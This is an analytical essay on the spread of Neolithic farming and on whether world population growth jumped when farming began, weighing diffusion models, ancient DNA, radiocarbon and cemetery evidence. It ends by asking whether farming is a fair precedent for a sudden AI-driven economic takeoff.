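Let *n* be the number of farmers per square kilometre, *r* the rate at which they multiply on empty land, and *K* the number the land can support. Let *D* be the migration rate, which is a quarter of the average squared distance that people move, divided by the time they take to move it. Along a line, the density then changes according to

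∂n/∂t = rn(1 − n/K) + D ∂²n/∂x²

The first term on the right is population growth, and the second is the effect of people moving from crowded places to emptier ones. At the leading edge, *n* is tiny compared with *K*, so the term in brackets is almost 1. Suppose that the density there falls off exponentially with distance, as e^(−k(x − vt)), where *v* is the speed of the front and *k* its steepness. Substituting this into the equation gives

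v = r/k + Dk

This has its lowest value when k = √(r/D), and that value is

v = 2√(rD)

A population that starts in a limited area eventually spreads at this lowest speed. The speed doesn't depend on *K*, so rich land holds more farmers but doesn't make the front move faster.

The simple model has an obvious flaw, which is that children start migrating as soon as they are born. Joaquim Fort and Vicenç Méndez corrected for this in *Time-Delayed Theory of the Neolithic Transition in Europe* (1999). Children stay with their parents until they are old enough to set up their own household, which delays each step of the advance. With a generation time of *T* years, the speed becomes

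v = 2√(rD) / (1 + rT/2)

With a growth rate *r* of 0.032 a year, a diffusion coefficient *D* of 15.4 km² a year and a generation time *T* of 25 years, the simple formula, 2√(*rD*), gives a speed of 1.4 km a year. The correction divides this by 1 + *rT*/2, or 1.4, which gives 1.0 km a year. These inputs imply that a frontier population doubled every 22 years and that people typically moved about 39 km per generation.

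The growth rate is in the middle of the range that Pinhasi and colleagues use, 0.029 to 0.035, and the amount of movement is also within their range. But they use longer generations, of 29 to 35 years. With a *T* of 32 years and the same movement per generation, the speed falls to 0.8 km a year. Their full ranges give speeds of 0.6 to 1.1 km a year, which overlaps most of the observed range.

The match is a weak test of the model. The inputs come from recent populations, not from Neolithic skeletons or villages, and published growth rates for such models range from 0.003 to 0.035 a year. The uncorrected formula also gives exactly 1 km a year if *r* is 0.02 and *D* is 12.5, the values in *Multiple Sources of the European Neolithic*. Baggaley and colleagues point out that the speed depends on the product of growth and migration, so neither can be inferred from the speed alone.

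The speed at which farming spread does not easily show whether farmers migrated or farming passed between neighbours. Pinhasi's team noted in 2005 that no model based on foragers learning to farm had predicted the observed speed. But Davison, Dolukhanov and colleagues observe in *Environmental effects on the spread of the Neolithic* that nearly the same equation describes migrating farmers and ideas passing from neighbour to neighbour. A learning model with the right parameter values could therefore produce a spread at the same speed.

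### Rivers, coasts and a long stop

Regions varied widely around the average. The first four rows below use dates from *Environmental effects*, and the last uses the dates for Britain and southern Sweden given earlier.

| Region | First farmers (BCE) |
|---|---|
| Greece | 6400–6000 |
| Lower and middle Danube | 5900–5500 |
| Tisza plain, Hungary | 5600–5500 |
| Plains of central Europe | 5600–4800, most probably around 5150 |
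| Britain and southern Sweden | About 4000 |

Farmers of the Linear Pottery culture (LBK) settled the central European plains on loess, a fertile, wind-blown soil that is easy to till. They spread along the Danube and Rhine at 4 to 6 km a year. At that speed, the roughly 1,000 km from Hungary to the Rhine would take about two centuries. Farming may have spread at 10 km a year along the western Mediterranean, although *Bayesian inference for a wavefront model of the Neolithisation of Europe* (2012) mentions lower estimates. The study also reports no clear sign that farming spread faster along the northern and Atlantic coasts.

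Ordinary short-distance migration cannot easily explain such speeds. Because *v* depends on the square root of *D*, a front 4 to 10 times as fast needs a migration rate 16 to 100 times as high. Davison and colleagues think it more plausible that people preferred to move along rivers and coasts, where travel was easier and the land was good. Even then, some migrants would have had to travel more than 250 km in 15 years to explain how fast the LBK spread.

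Genetic evidence also suggests that some people moved ahead of the main spread of farming. Tsoupas, Reyna-Blanco and colleagues (2025), in *Local increases in admixture with hunter-gatherers followed the initial expansion*, simulated the spread from Anatolia to central Europe and compared the results with DNA from 67 ancient people. The best simulations included a few long-distance moves, which made up about 2 percent of all migration. Without these moves, only 0.03 percent of the runs put farmers and foragers in the right places at the right dates.

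The need for jumps seems well founded, but their length is uncertain. The team set the average jump at about 800 km, and its model no longer reproduced the genetic data when the average was 300 km. But other researchers, modelling radiocarbon dates from the central Balkans, have estimated moves of 88 to 150 km.

The advance then stopped for more than a thousand years. LBK farmers were on the plains of Germany and Poland, at most a few hundred kilometres from the Baltic coast, by the late sixth millennium BCE, but farming reached Denmark and southern Sweden only around 4000 BCE. Coastal foragers there lived well on fish, shellfish and seals, and they knew about the farmers, since they acquired stone axes from them.

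Isern, Fort and Vander Linden (2012), in *Space Competition and Time Delays in Human Range Expansions*, attribute the delay to those foragers. They used 902 dates to track the front along a corridor from the Balkans to the North Sea, and found that it moved at a roughly constant speed across central Europe and slowed markedly in the north. Known forager sites also become denser towards the North Sea. In their model, dense foragers leave incoming farmers less land and fewer directions to move in, and the front slows much as it does in the dated record, though less abruptly.

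Climate is the main competing explanation. Wheat and barley from Southwest Asia did badly in cold, wet places, and the front also slowed in the Alps. Isern's team treats the effect of climate as negligible because farmers apparently dropped the crops that failed and kept the productive ones. But farmers left with only one or two reliable crops would still have been at greater risk of famine, so this dismissal seems too quick. The number of forager sites is also an imperfect measure of population, because it partly reflects how well sites survive and how hard archaeologists have looked for them. Climate and foragers were probably both obstacles, but neither explains why farmers, after waiting a thousand years, settled Britain, Denmark and southern Sweden at nearly the same time.

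### Millet on the road west

Farming in northern China also spread in steps. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Multiple waves of westward dry-land agriculture expansions along the East Silk Road*, studied the corridor of about 1,500 km from Xi'an to Dunhuang, on the edge of the western deserts. They combined dates on millet grains with carbon measurements from human bones and other finds, and identified four westward expansions, at about 5850, 4550, 3550 and 2550 BCE. If the first began at the eastern end and the last reached the western end, millet farming spread along the corridor at an average of less than half a kilometre a year.

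The earliest expansion is the least certain. At Dadiwan, a long-lived village near the eastern end, the team directly dated 29 millet samples, and ten of the dates conflicted with the layers the grains came from. One grain dates to between about 5970 and 5740 BCE, and the next oldest sample is about 1,300 years younger. The other 27 date from after 4050 BCE, which fits the bone evidence that people in northern China began to eat large amounts of millet around then. The team found only 41 millet grains in more than 12,000 litres of soil from the early layers, so millet was probably a minor crop during the first expansion.

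### A change of diet at the shore

The average speed at which farming spread across a continent does not show what happened in the places farmers reached. The best-known evidence on that comes from the bones of people who lived by the sea. Eating seafood raises carbon-13 in bone, much as eating maize or millet does. Northern Europe had neither crop at the time, so a high value there points to fish, shellfish or seal.

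In 1981 the Danish physicist Henrik Tauber reported that coastal foragers in Denmark had carbon isotope values between roughly −10 and −15 parts per thousand, while the farmers who came after them had values near −20. Michael Richards, Rick Schulting and Robert Hedges found a similar contrast in Britain in 2003. Coastal foragers had eaten a great deal of seafood, and early farmers almost none, even when they were buried close to the sea. The change came at the start of the Neolithic, around 4000 BCE, and the three researchers called it sharp.

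Nicky Milner and her colleagues objected in 2004 that the bones conflict with other evidence, since Danish farmers kept adding to shell heaps and using fishing gear on the coast. The few forager skeletons from Britain come mostly from a handful of sites, so the contrast between foragers and farmers may partly be a difference between places.

Their other objection is that small amounts of seafood have little effect on collagen values. If a diet with no seafood gives a value of −21 and one with seafood as its only protein gives −12, a person who got a tenth of their protein from the sea would have a value of about −20. That is within the ordinary variation among people who ate no seafood. Hedges accepted that a larger share, perhaps a fifth, might go unnoticed.

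Cooking pots help resolve this. Oliver Craig and his colleagues found residues of fish and other aquatic food in the pots of early farmers around the western Baltic, so some of them clearly kept fishing. British pots from the same period contain plenty of milk fat and almost no trace of seafood. The main source of protein therefore changed in both countries, and the switch was close to complete in Britain, but fish remained a minor part of the diet in Denmark.

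Radiocarbon dating can't show that the change took less than a century or two. The sea holds older carbon than the air, so the bones of people who lived on seafood appear up to about 400 years too old until a laboratory corrects the dates. An error in the correction could create a false gap between the last foragers and the first farmers, or hide a real one.

### Migrants or learners?

A sudden change in the bones found in one district might mean that its people took up farming within a few generations, or that other people moved in. Ancient DNA can distinguish these explanations. In 2024 Morten Allentoft and colleagues published the genomes of 100 people who lived in Denmark over a span of more than 7,000 years. The foragers' ancestry had hardly changed for thousands of years. About 5,900 years ago, people whose ancestors came from Anatolia replaced them, and the foragers contributed little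 ancestry to the later population. A 2019 study of British genomes reached a similar conclusion.

The Danish diet changed abruptly mainly because the population did. Few if any fishing communities along the Danish coast seem to have taken up farming. The newcomers' ancestors in Anatolia were local foragers who had slowly adopted farming thousands of years earlier.

LaPolice, Williams and Huber (2025), in *Modeling the European Neolithic expansion suggests predominant within-group mating*, estimated how much foragers across Europe learned farming from farmers. They simulated individual farmers and foragers who moved, had children, competed for land and died, and gave each forager a yearly chance of taking up farming that depended on how many farmers lived nearby. They then looked for the learning rate that best reproduced the ancestry of 618 Neolithic Europeans.

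The best estimate is that about 0.1 percent of farmers at the front, or roughly one in a thousand, converted a forager to farming each year. This learning made the front advance only 0.5 percent faster. Earlier studies, which were based only on the front's speed, allowed learning to account for up to 40 percent of that speed.

Ancestry is a much better guide than speed to how much farming spread through learning, because learning affects it far more. When a forager takes up farming, their children are farmers too and carry forager genes onward with the front, so a little learning at every step adds up over a hundred generations. When the learning rate in the simulations was above 0.3 percent a year, farmer ancestry fell below half across most of the map, while the speed barely changed. In the real data, farmer ancestry falls by only about 8 percentage points for every 1,000 km from Anatolia.

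The published margins of about 1 percent either way understate the uncertainty in the estimate, since the rate ranged from 0.07 percent for the earliest skeletons to 0.13 percent for the latest. The model also assumes that farmers never returned to foraging. It uses a simple bell curve for how far people moved, because nobody has measured Neolithic journeys directly. Marriage between farmers and foragers has almost the same effect on ancestry as learning. If there was no learning at all, fewer than 3 percent of matings could have been between the two groups. "Learning" in the model also includes foragers whom farmers forced to give up their way of life.

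Even allowing for these doubts, learning did not play a large part in farming's spread across Europe, but it may have mattered more in other regions. At the early millet sites near Beijing, the descendants of local foragers became farmers. *Cultural Diffusion Was the Main Driving Mechanism of the Neolithic Transition* attributes the spread of herding in southern Africa chiefly to learning, though that case involved livestock, not crops. Within Southwest Asia, farming spread without much change in ancestry, which researchers have usually taken as evidence of learning rather than migration. LaPolice and colleagues show that this inference is unreliable. In their simulations, learning rates between 0.5 and 10 percent a year left local ancestry largely in place, even though migration still accounted for most of the speed of the spread.

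### One valley and a continent

The wave-of-advance model gives a rough estimate of how long the change took in one place. Once the first farmers arrive, their numbers follow an S-shaped curve, growing from 10 to 90 percent of what the land can support in about 4.4/*r* years, where *r* is their initial annual growth rate. That is about 140 years if *r* is 0.032, and 220 if it is 0.02. In the same model, farming takes several thousand years to cross Europe.

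Someone who lived to 60 in such a valley could have seen the number of farms along its forest edge grow from a few to several times as many. Even if every valley had changed within a single generation, the change would still look gradual over the whole continent. In many places, the number of farmers fell steeply after they had filled the land.

The change was also sudden only on the land that farmers wanted. Tsoupas's team estimates that farmers and foragers competed for only about a fifth of their resources, perhaps because the first farmers settled on soils that foragers seldom used. The two groups could therefore live near each other for centuries, as they did in the Iron Gates, a gorge on the Danube, with very little intermarriage.

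Tsoupas and colleagues compared six accounts of how mixing between farmers and hunter-gatherers changed over time and place. The best match, with a probability of 77 percent, was one in which mixing began near zero when farmers arrived in a district and then increased. By the end, perhaps 5 percent of contacts between the groups led to mixing. The increase lasted about 1,750 years, but the plausible range is 50 to 3,400 years, so its length is much less certain than its direction. Other researchers have estimated a few centuries for Germany and up to 840 years for Hungary.

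Foragers survived in parts of western Germany long after farming arrived. In Tsoupas's data, a forager from Blätterhöhle, a cave in the region, died in about 3770 BCE, well over a thousand years after LBK farmers got there. Two groups of farmers from the same cave date to about 3870 and 3470 BCE. Some of them had up to 85 percent forager ancestry, which suggests that the separation between the two peoples had begun to break down by then.

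## Did population growth jump when farming began?

Population must have risen in the valleys that farmers settled, because a hectare of wheat feeds more people than a hectare of forest. The larger claim in the growth models is that the growth rate of the whole world's population rose to a new level. The models use population as a stand-in for early output because, as *Ten Thousand Years of Prehistory* argues, the gains from better techniques went almost entirely into supporting more people. The case for an abrupt break in growth therefore depends on how well we can estimate the world's population in 10,000 or 5000 BCE.

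### One series and its copies

*Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer 1993) lists estimates of world population from one million BCE to 1990. The estimates for 10,000 BCE to 1900 CE come from McEvedy and Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* (1978), which covers the world country by country. The table shows the part of Kremer's list that spans the rise of farming, with the average growth rate from each date to the next.

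| Date | World population (millions) | Growth to the next date (% a year) | Doubling time at that rate (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 4 | 0.0045 | 15,500 |
| 5000 BCE | 5 | 0.034 | 2,100 |
| 4000 BCE | 7 | 0.069 | 1,000 |
| 3000 BCE | 14 | 0.066 | 1,100 |
| 2000 BCE | 27 | 0.062 | 1,100 |
| 1000 BCE | 50 | 0.139 | 500 |
| 500 BCE | 100 | 0.135 | 510 |
| 200 BCE | 150 | 0.062 | 1,100 |
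| 1 CE | 170 | 0.056 | 1,200 |

In this series, population grows barely faster between 10,000 and 5000 BCE than in the last ice age. Kremer's ice age rate, 0.0031 percent a year, comes from older estimates by the ecologist Edward Deevey. The growth rate then rises more than sevenfold between 5000 and 4000 BCE and doubles in the following millennium. By 5000 BCE, people in the northern Levant had been living mainly on their crops for about 3,000 years, and their predecessors had begun cultivating about 1,500 years before that.

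If the figures for the first two dates were both right, growth could not have accelerated much before the second date, despite the long gap between them. At the ice-age rate, 4 million people would have become about 4.7 million by 5000 BCE. Growth at the later rate of 0.034 percent would make up the difference to 5 million in about two centuries, so the acceleration would have begun around 5200 BCE.

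Hanson took the same numbers from DeLong, who had followed Kremer in using McEvedy and Jones. According to a summary by EPFL, the Swiss technical university, McEvedy and Jones dated the first upswing in world population to about 5000 BCE, with growth of 50 percent over the next millennium and a doubling in each one after that until 1000 BCE. In Hanson's fit, farming overtakes hunting in 4856 BCE and doubles every 909 years. Both results, which make farming look like a distinct growth mode, are close to the estimates McEvedy and Jones had published twenty years earlier. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* also used DeLong's series to argue that growth rates rise roughly in line with the size of the economy.

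Other population histories give little independent support. DeLong compared several and found their estimates close, but warned that this agreement does not show they are correct. Some also draw on the same data. According to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), the economist Angus Maddison used McEvedy and Jones to fill gaps in his own data and drew heavily on them for everything before 1500.

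### How McEvedy and Jones reached their figures

The graphs in the atlas begin only in 400 BCE. For the ice age, McEvedy and Jones estimated the population from how much land people occupied and how densely they could have lived on it. Gorillas live at about one per square kilometre. Early humans ate meat as well as plants, and meat-eaters need more land, so McEvedy and Jones assumed one person per ten square kilometres. They checked this against the density of Aboriginal Australians. The early human species *Homo erectus* had a range of about 68 million square kilometres, and if a quarter of that was habitable, this density gives a population of about 1.7 million. Our own species later spread into the far north, Australia and the Americas, which roughly doubled the territory. Allowing also for better weather, they concluded that the population was approaching 4 million by 10,000 BCE.

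In this series, therefore, growth before farming comes almost entirely from people moving into new land. The method assumes the same density throughout, so it cannot show whether the population within any one region was rising or falling.

For Europe, they again worked from densities, assuming that foragers rarely reached 0.1 people per square kilometre and that early farmers ordinarily lived at about one. This gave Europe a quarter of a million people before farming and more than 2 million by 3000 BCE. They also placed Europe's Neolithic revolution in the fifth millennium BCE, although farmers had reached Greece by about 6400 BCE and the plains of central Europe before 5000 BCE. Their date may be late partly because radiocarbon dates had not yet been corrected. If they also dated farming too late in other regions, their upswing in world population comes too late as well.

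McEvedy and Jones acknowledged that their figures were uncertain. They left out words such as "perhaps" because they found them tedious to read, and thought that careful reasoning usually leads to an answer "fairly certain within an order of magnitude". They denied pulling their figures out of the sky, then conceded that they occasionally did.

Errors of that size are fatal to any comparison of growth rates over short periods. If two estimates made *T* years apart could each be wrong by a factor *f* in either direction, the growth rate between them could be wrong by as much as

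2 ln(*f*) / *T*

If *f* is 2 and the dates are 5,000 years apart, this is 0.028 percent a year, six times the rate in the first row of the table. If they are 1,000 years apart, it is 0.14 percent, as high as any rate in the table.

The estimate for 5000 BCE matters most because it determines how growth before that date compares with growth after it. It is also the only date for which DeLong found serious disagreement. Blaxter had published an estimate of around 40 million, about eight times as high as the others. The next table keeps 4 million for 10,000 BCE and 50 million for 1000 BCE and changes only the estimate for 5000 BCE.

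| Population in 5000 BCE | Growth 10,000–5000 BCE (% a year) | Growth 5000–1000 BCE (% a year) | Change in the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 0.0045 | 0.058 | Rises 13-fold |
| 10 million | 0.018 | 0.040 | Roughly doubles |
| 40 million | 0.046 | 0.0056 | Falls by seven-eighths |

The starting figure is uncertain too. BioNumbers' *Human Population Size at onset of Neolithic 10000 years before present* gives an estimate of 6 million. If both that estimate and the 5 million for 5000 BCE were right, the world's population would have shrunk during the first 3,000 years of farming.

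Kremer knew that the early figures were rough, but argued that because prehistoric growth was certainly tiny, even a large proportional error would be tiny in percentage points. That is a fair defence of his regression, which compares prehistoric growth with the far higher rates of recent centuries. It doesn't help us tell whether growth jumped when farming began, because that requires comparing the tiny rates before and after.

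Kremer also worried that a theory held by McEvedy and Jones might have shaped the atlas's estimates. As far as he could tell, they believed that population rises after a major invention such as farming and then levels off until the next one. He pointed out that such a bias would work against his own theory, that growth keeps speeding up. It would favour Hanson's model, which looks for a few separate growth modes and may have recovered a view that McEvedy and Jones already held in 1978.

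### Garfinkel's audit and Christiano's objections

Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, came to a similar conclusion about the data in his 2020 post *Does economic history point toward a singularity*. He was testing whether growth had sped up steadily since the rise of farming, as the hyperbolic account requires. As far as he could tell, all of Kremer's estimates from 10,000 to 400 BCE came from "a single speculative paragraph" in a book published decades earlier. He described many of the data points as close to "armchair guesses".

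Garfinkel then took the figures at face value and fitted the equation behind the hyperbolic account to them, using population as the measure of size, to estimate the scale effect *B*. If the growth rate rises in proportion to population, as Kremer claimed, *B* is 1. If growth is steadily exponential, *B* is 0. For the years up to 1700, Garfinkel's estimate of *B* lay between about −0.2 and 0.5, so the data were consistent with steady exponential growth but not with Kremer's claim.

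When he instead gave long intervals more weight than short ones, *B* was clearly above zero for most of the period, but mostly because of a single interval, 10,000 to 5000 BCE. Without that interval, the series showed no clear acceleration until around the Industrial Revolution. The whole case for a break in the series when farming began therefore depends on how much world population grew in those 5,000 years, and McEvedy and Jones had almost no evidence about that.

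Paul Christiano agreed that much of the early data was made up, and that an error of a factor of 1.5 in the population of year 1 would be enough to distort the comparison between the periods before and after it. But he argued that when the data are bad, people should fall back on what they would have believed without them. He thought continuous but irregular acceleration was the better starting point, because a theory with three separate growth modes has more adjustable parameters. He also thought the three modes fit the reliable data, from 1500 onward, terribly, and that the premodern figures made up only about a third of the relevant evidence.

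Christiano also argued from population totals. If population grew fivefold between year 0 and 1700, the same rate over the previous 10,000 years would have multiplied it by about 13,000. Nobody is that uncertain about prehistoric numbers, so growth must have been slower earlier. The argument also holds with Kremer's figures, which give 3.6-fold growth from year 1 to 1700. At that rate, population would have grown about 1,800-fold over the earlier period, from only about 90,000 people in 10,000 BCE, which is far too few.

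Population growth sped up at some point between 10,000 BCE and year 1, but this doesn't show that it sped up continuously. In Kremer's series, population grew by 0.071 percent a year from 5000 BCE to year 1 and by 0.075 percent a year from then to 1700. All of that acceleration could therefore have come from one change near the beginning of the period, as in Hanson's model.

The two sides disagreed less about farming than their dispute suggests. Christiano wrote that the shift from hunting and gathering to farming was the one change that looked likely in principle to cause a discontinuity. If total food is what people find plus what they make, and only the second part grows, overall growth will jump as that part becomes large. Garfinkel was mainly interested in the Industrial Revolution. He thought growth before farming was probably driven mostly by changes in climate and human evolution,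 and too messy to call a growth mode.

Garfinkel and Christiano also disagreed about archaeological evidence that doesn't come from McEvedy and Jones. Garfinkel had looked at published graphs of radiocarbon dates from several regions, and most showed a large, short burst of growth followed by a flat or falling population. Christiano said that random growth around a smooth trend would produce similar graphs, and that Garfinkel had linked the bursts to farming after the fact. He also doubted that radiocarbon dates can track population when people are changing how they live and what they make. Garfinkel thought there was about a one in three chance that the dates were useless for settling the dispute.

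### Birth rates in cemeteries

The French palaeodemographer Jean-Pierre Bocquet-Appel looked for a change in births. From the early 2000s, he collected counts of skeletons from cemeteries and calculated what share of the people who died at age 5 or older had died before 20. He left out the youngest children because their bones decay easily and many communities buried infants elsewhere. When a population has a higher birth rate, a larger share of its living members are young, and so are a larger share of its dead. This method has an advantage over others because the share of young dead responds to growth itself, whereas calculating a growth rate from population size requires two good estimates of that size.

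He also counted time from the local arrival of farming, so year zero is about 6400 BCE for a cemetery in Greece and about 4000 BCE for one in Denmark. Averaging the two by calendar date would have spread any sudden change over more than two thousand years.

Bocquet-Appel found that the share of young skeletons rose soon after farming arrived, first in Europe and later in North America, and he called the change the Neolithic demographic transition. He thought that women who lived in settlements and ate more starchy food weaned their children earlier and became pregnant again sooner. Deaths among small children then rose, probably because of disease in crowded villages, and growth slowed.

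*The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe* reports more recent results of this kind. The share of young skeletons was steady among the last foragers, rose for about 720 years after farming began, and then held roughly level for nearly 1,000 years. The median share rose from 0.16 to 0.27, a statistically significant difference. A later dip, which might mark a fall in population, is not significant, and neither is the long-term upward trend within the Neolithic.

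The change is suspiciously large, though. In a growing population, the odds that a given skeleton belongs to a young person increase by a factor of about e^(*rd*), where *r* is the annual growth rate and *d* is the gap between the average ages at death of the young and the adults. A rise in the share of young skeletons from 0.16 to 0.27 takes the odds from about 0.20 to 0.37. With a gap of 34 years, growth alone could cause that only if the population grew by about 1.8 percent a year, which would multiply it several hundred thousand times over 720 years.

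No population grew like this. Some of the rise must reflect higher death rates among older children and teenagers, which would add young skeletons without any population growth, and some may reflect changes in who was buried in a grave. The 720 years may also combine shorter bursts of growth in different places. The index is good evidence that births rose when farming arrived, and it dates the change well, but it can't show how fast the population grew.

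### Counting radiocarbon dates

Most of the recent work on prehistoric population uses summed radiocarbon dates. More people leave more hearths, bones and burnt grain, so a more populous period should supply more dated samples. Each date covers a range of possible calendar years, with a probability for each year. Researchers add up these probabilities for hundreds or thousands of samples, usually after combining dates from the same phase of a site so that they don't overestimate the population of a heavily dated village. They then simulate what the curve would look like if the population had grown steadily, and check whether the real curve falls outside the simulated range.

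Jabran Zahid, Erick Robinson and Robert Kelly used this method in 2016 to test the effect of farming. They assembled 7,900 dates from Wyoming and Colorado, where everyone was a forager between 13,000 and 6,000 years ago. The population there grew about 0.04 percent a year over that period, with many short ups and downs. They found about the same long-run rate in societies elsewhere that were taking up farming, and concluded that climate or human biology, rather than how people got their food, had set the pace of growth.

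A rate of 0.04 percent would multiply a population 16-fold in 7,000 years. It is about nine times the rate at which the world grew between 10,000 and 5000 BCE in McEvedy and Jones's series, so the two rates can't both describe typical foragers. The Wyoming and Colorado foragers may not have been typical, because people had reached the Americas only a few thousand years earlier and were still filling the continent, whereas foragers in Africa and southern Asia had occupied their land for tens of thousands of years.

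Some of the apparent growth may also come from the loss of older remains. Todd Surovell and colleagues estimated this loss in 2009 by comparing the number of dated volcanic deposits with the number of eruptions recorded in ice cores. By their formula, a population that never grew would seem to grow by about 0.011 percent a year 10,000 years ago and by 0.017 percent a year 6,000 years ago. Researchers can correct for this, but the correction is a large fraction of the rate they want to measure. The method therefore cannot detect a long-run difference of a hundredth of a percent a year between the growth rates of foragers and farmers.

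Other biases are larger over shorter periods, and could exaggerate a population boom or create the appearance of one. Farmers built heavier houses, dug storage pits and burned straw and grain, so they may have left more datable material per person than foragers did. If they left twice as much, and replaced the foragers of a region over 300 years, the summed dates would double even if the population stayed the same size. That would look like growth of 0.23 percent a year. Excavators also choose what to date, and the first farmers of a region attract more attention than the people who lived there 500 years later.

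A deeper problem with comparing long-run averages is that they can hide short-term growth and collapse. In *Why are population growth rate estimates of past and present hunter–gatherers so different?*, Tallavaara and Jørgensen (2020) point out that growth rates of living foragers are orders of magnitude higher than those archaeologists infer for past ones. They argue that the two kinds of estimate measure different things, because archaeological evidence is too coarse to pick up real population dynamics. If a group grows by 1 percent a year for 99 years and then loses 63 percent of its members in a famine, its long-run growth is about zero, and an archaeologist whose dates are good to within a century or two would detect no change. Two societies with the same average growth of 0.04 percent could have had quite different birth rates and different luck with disasters.

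### Booms and busts

In a 2013 paper, Stephen Shennan and colleagues used summed radiocarbon dates to track population in central and north-western Europe between 8,000 and 4,000 years ago. After farming arrived, the number of dates in most regions rose quickly, stayed high for some centuries, and then fell well below its peak, rather than growing steadily as they had expected. They found no match between these falls and changes in climate, and suggested that the causes lay within the farming societies, though they called this speculative.

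Similar booms occurred at Europe's edges. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* finds a marked rise in the central Mediterranean from about 6150 BCE, when farming arrived, to a peak around 5550 BCE. *Estimating the relative importance of demic and cultural diffusion* cites studies that found a rise in several parts of Scandinavia about 6,000 years ago, also when farming arrived. The Scandinavian rise followed a migration, so it began with the arrival of a new population rather than an increase in births among the existing one.

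Cortell-Nicolau, Rivas and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic interactions between the last hunter-gatherers and the first farmers*, modelled the arrival of farmers as two populations competing for the same land. They fitted the model to dates from eastern Iberia, Denmark and the Japanese island of Kyushu, and estimated that farmers started at about 14 percent of the number of foragers. In the model, farmers who start at a tenth of the number of foragers usually outnumber them within 400 years.

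This result doesn't require a large gap in growth rates. In one set of runs, foragers can grow by 1.5 percent a year and farmers by 2 percent, and the farmers outcompete the foragers partly because farmland can support more people. The ranges of growth rates that Cortell-Nicolau's team took from earlier work also overlap, at 0.1 to 2.2 percent for foragers and 1.5 to 7 percent for farmers and their migrants together. So farming may have increased the number of people the land could support much more than the rate at which they could multiply.

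A higher population ceiling produces a temporary jump in growth. Suppose a region's population quadruples in the first 500 years of farming, halves over the next 500, and then stays level for 1,000 years. Average growth is 0.28 percent a year over the first 500 years, 0.07 percent over the first 1,000, and 0.035 percent over all 2,000. The last figure is almost the same as the long-run rate Zahid's team found for foragers. Their result and Shennan's can therefore both be right, because Zahid's team averaged growth over millennia while Shennan looked at changes over centuries.

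Newer work has added to the evidence for the busts. In 2024, Philip Riris and colleagues compared summed dates from 16 regions over 30,000 years and found that farming and herding societies were more vulnerable to downturns, though also better at recovering from them. The same year, Frederik Seersholm and colleagues reported plague DNA in about 17 percent of 108 people from Scandinavian tombs of the late Neolithic, when the population there was falling. Plague may have caused that decline, or a population already in trouble may have caught the disease more easily.

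### Population size from genes

Living people's DNA contains a rough record of how large their ancestors' populations were. Two people from a small population tend to share a recent ancestor, while in a large population the shared ancestor usually lived much longer ago. When a population grows quickly, many lines of descent branch off at about the same time. In 2011, Christopher Gignoux, Brenna Henn and Joanna Mountain applied these patterns to mitochondrial DNA, which people inherit only from their mothers. They sorted lineages into those associated with farmers and those associated with foragers, and estimated how each group had grown.

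One genetic study found population expansions in Europe, south-eastern Asia and sub-Saharan Africa within the last 10,000 years, at dates that matched the beginning of farming in each region. Populations grew about five times as fast as in earlier forager expansions. This is the clearest genetic claim that growth itself sped up, but it conflicts with the long-run result from radiocarbon dates.

The method estimates effective population size, the size of an idealised population with the same genetic variety. A commenter on Garfinkel's post explained why this is a poor guide to the number of people. For humans, effective size is only around ten thousand, and it can fall while the real population rises. If a tribe with better technology wipes out a distant tribe and fills its land, the number of people may grow, but the genetic variety the victims carried disappears. Garfinkel had hoped that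 at least the growth rates might be usable, but he replied that the commenter was most likely right.

A burst in genetic lineages could reflect one group replacing another rather than growth in the total population. Europe's early farmers descended mainly from Anatolian migrants, who replaced most of the foragers. The migrants' lineages would have multiplied across the continent even if each farmer had only taken the place of one forager. The estimated dates of such bursts also depend on assumed mutation rates, and an error of a fifth would move an expansion by up to 2,000 years.

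Ancient DNA offers a better test of local population size. Harald Ringbauer and colleagues (2021) examined the DNA of 1,785 ancient people for long stretches that were identical on both copies of a chromosome. These stretches are common in people whose parents were distantly related, as parents often are in small communities. In many regions, they became much rarer around or soon after the time settled farming began. Farmers therefore chose partners from a larger pool than foragers did, which fits denser settlement. But the pool can also grow because people travel farther to marry, and its size doesn't show how fast the population grew.

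### Where growth changed, and how suddenly

The evidence supports a real and fairly quick local jump in population growth. Cemeteries and radiocarbon dates have different biases, yet both point to a few centuries of growth right after farming arrived. *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe* compared the two directly and took their agreement as support for using summed radiocarbon dates. That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because any two smoothed curves that rise once and then level off will match fairly well. Nearly all of this evidence comes from Europe, where farming arrived already developed. In regions where people domesticated their own crops, they ate a mixture of wild and farmed food for thousands of years, and growth may have increased far more gradually.

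The growth rate of the world's population almost certainly increased. Kremer's figures imply average growth of 0.037 percent a year from 10,000 BCE to year 1. If population had always grown at that rate, only about 2,000 people would have been alive in 30,000 BCE, when humans already lived in Africa, Asia, Europe and Australia. The conclusion holds even if the population in 10,000 BCE was 12 million, three times Kremer's figure. The average rate would then be 0.027 percent, which still implies only about 300 people in 50,000 BCE.

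That calculation shows that growth sped up, but not when. With one estimate for 10,000 BCE and the next for 5000 BCE, we can't distinguish a sudden change from a gradual one, and the steep rise after 5000 BCE is as uncertain as the 5 million it starts from. A gradual change is the better guess, because farming began in different regions thousands of years apart and then took thousands more to spread. Suppose that farming raised numbers tenfold wherever it arrived, the difference in density that McEvedy and Jones assumed for Europe, and that it reached everyone over 8,000 years. World population would then grow by an average of about 0.03 percent a year. That average would come from local booms at different times, so no region would need to grow at that rate for long.

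Farming may not have started the increase in population growth. If foragers in Wyoming and Colorado grew by 0.04 percent a year after the ice age, and foragers elsewhere grew at a similar rate, world growth had already sped up before farming reached most people. The warmer climate would then have caused part of the growth that Hanson's curve attributes to farming. Summed radiocarbon dates from Africa and southern Asia, where foragers were not filling empty land, would best test this, but archaeologists have dated far fewer sites there than in Europe and North America.

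## Is the rise of farming a usable precedent for AI takeoff?

People who cite farming as a precedent for a sudden AI takeoff argue in three steps. World economic growth quickly became much faster when people took up farming. AI could cause another such speedup. We should therefore expect that speedup to be sudden too. Each step can fail even if the others hold. Growth may have sped up gradually in the Neolithic, AI may never raise growth as much as farming did, and whatever set the pace of change among early farmers may not apply to AI.

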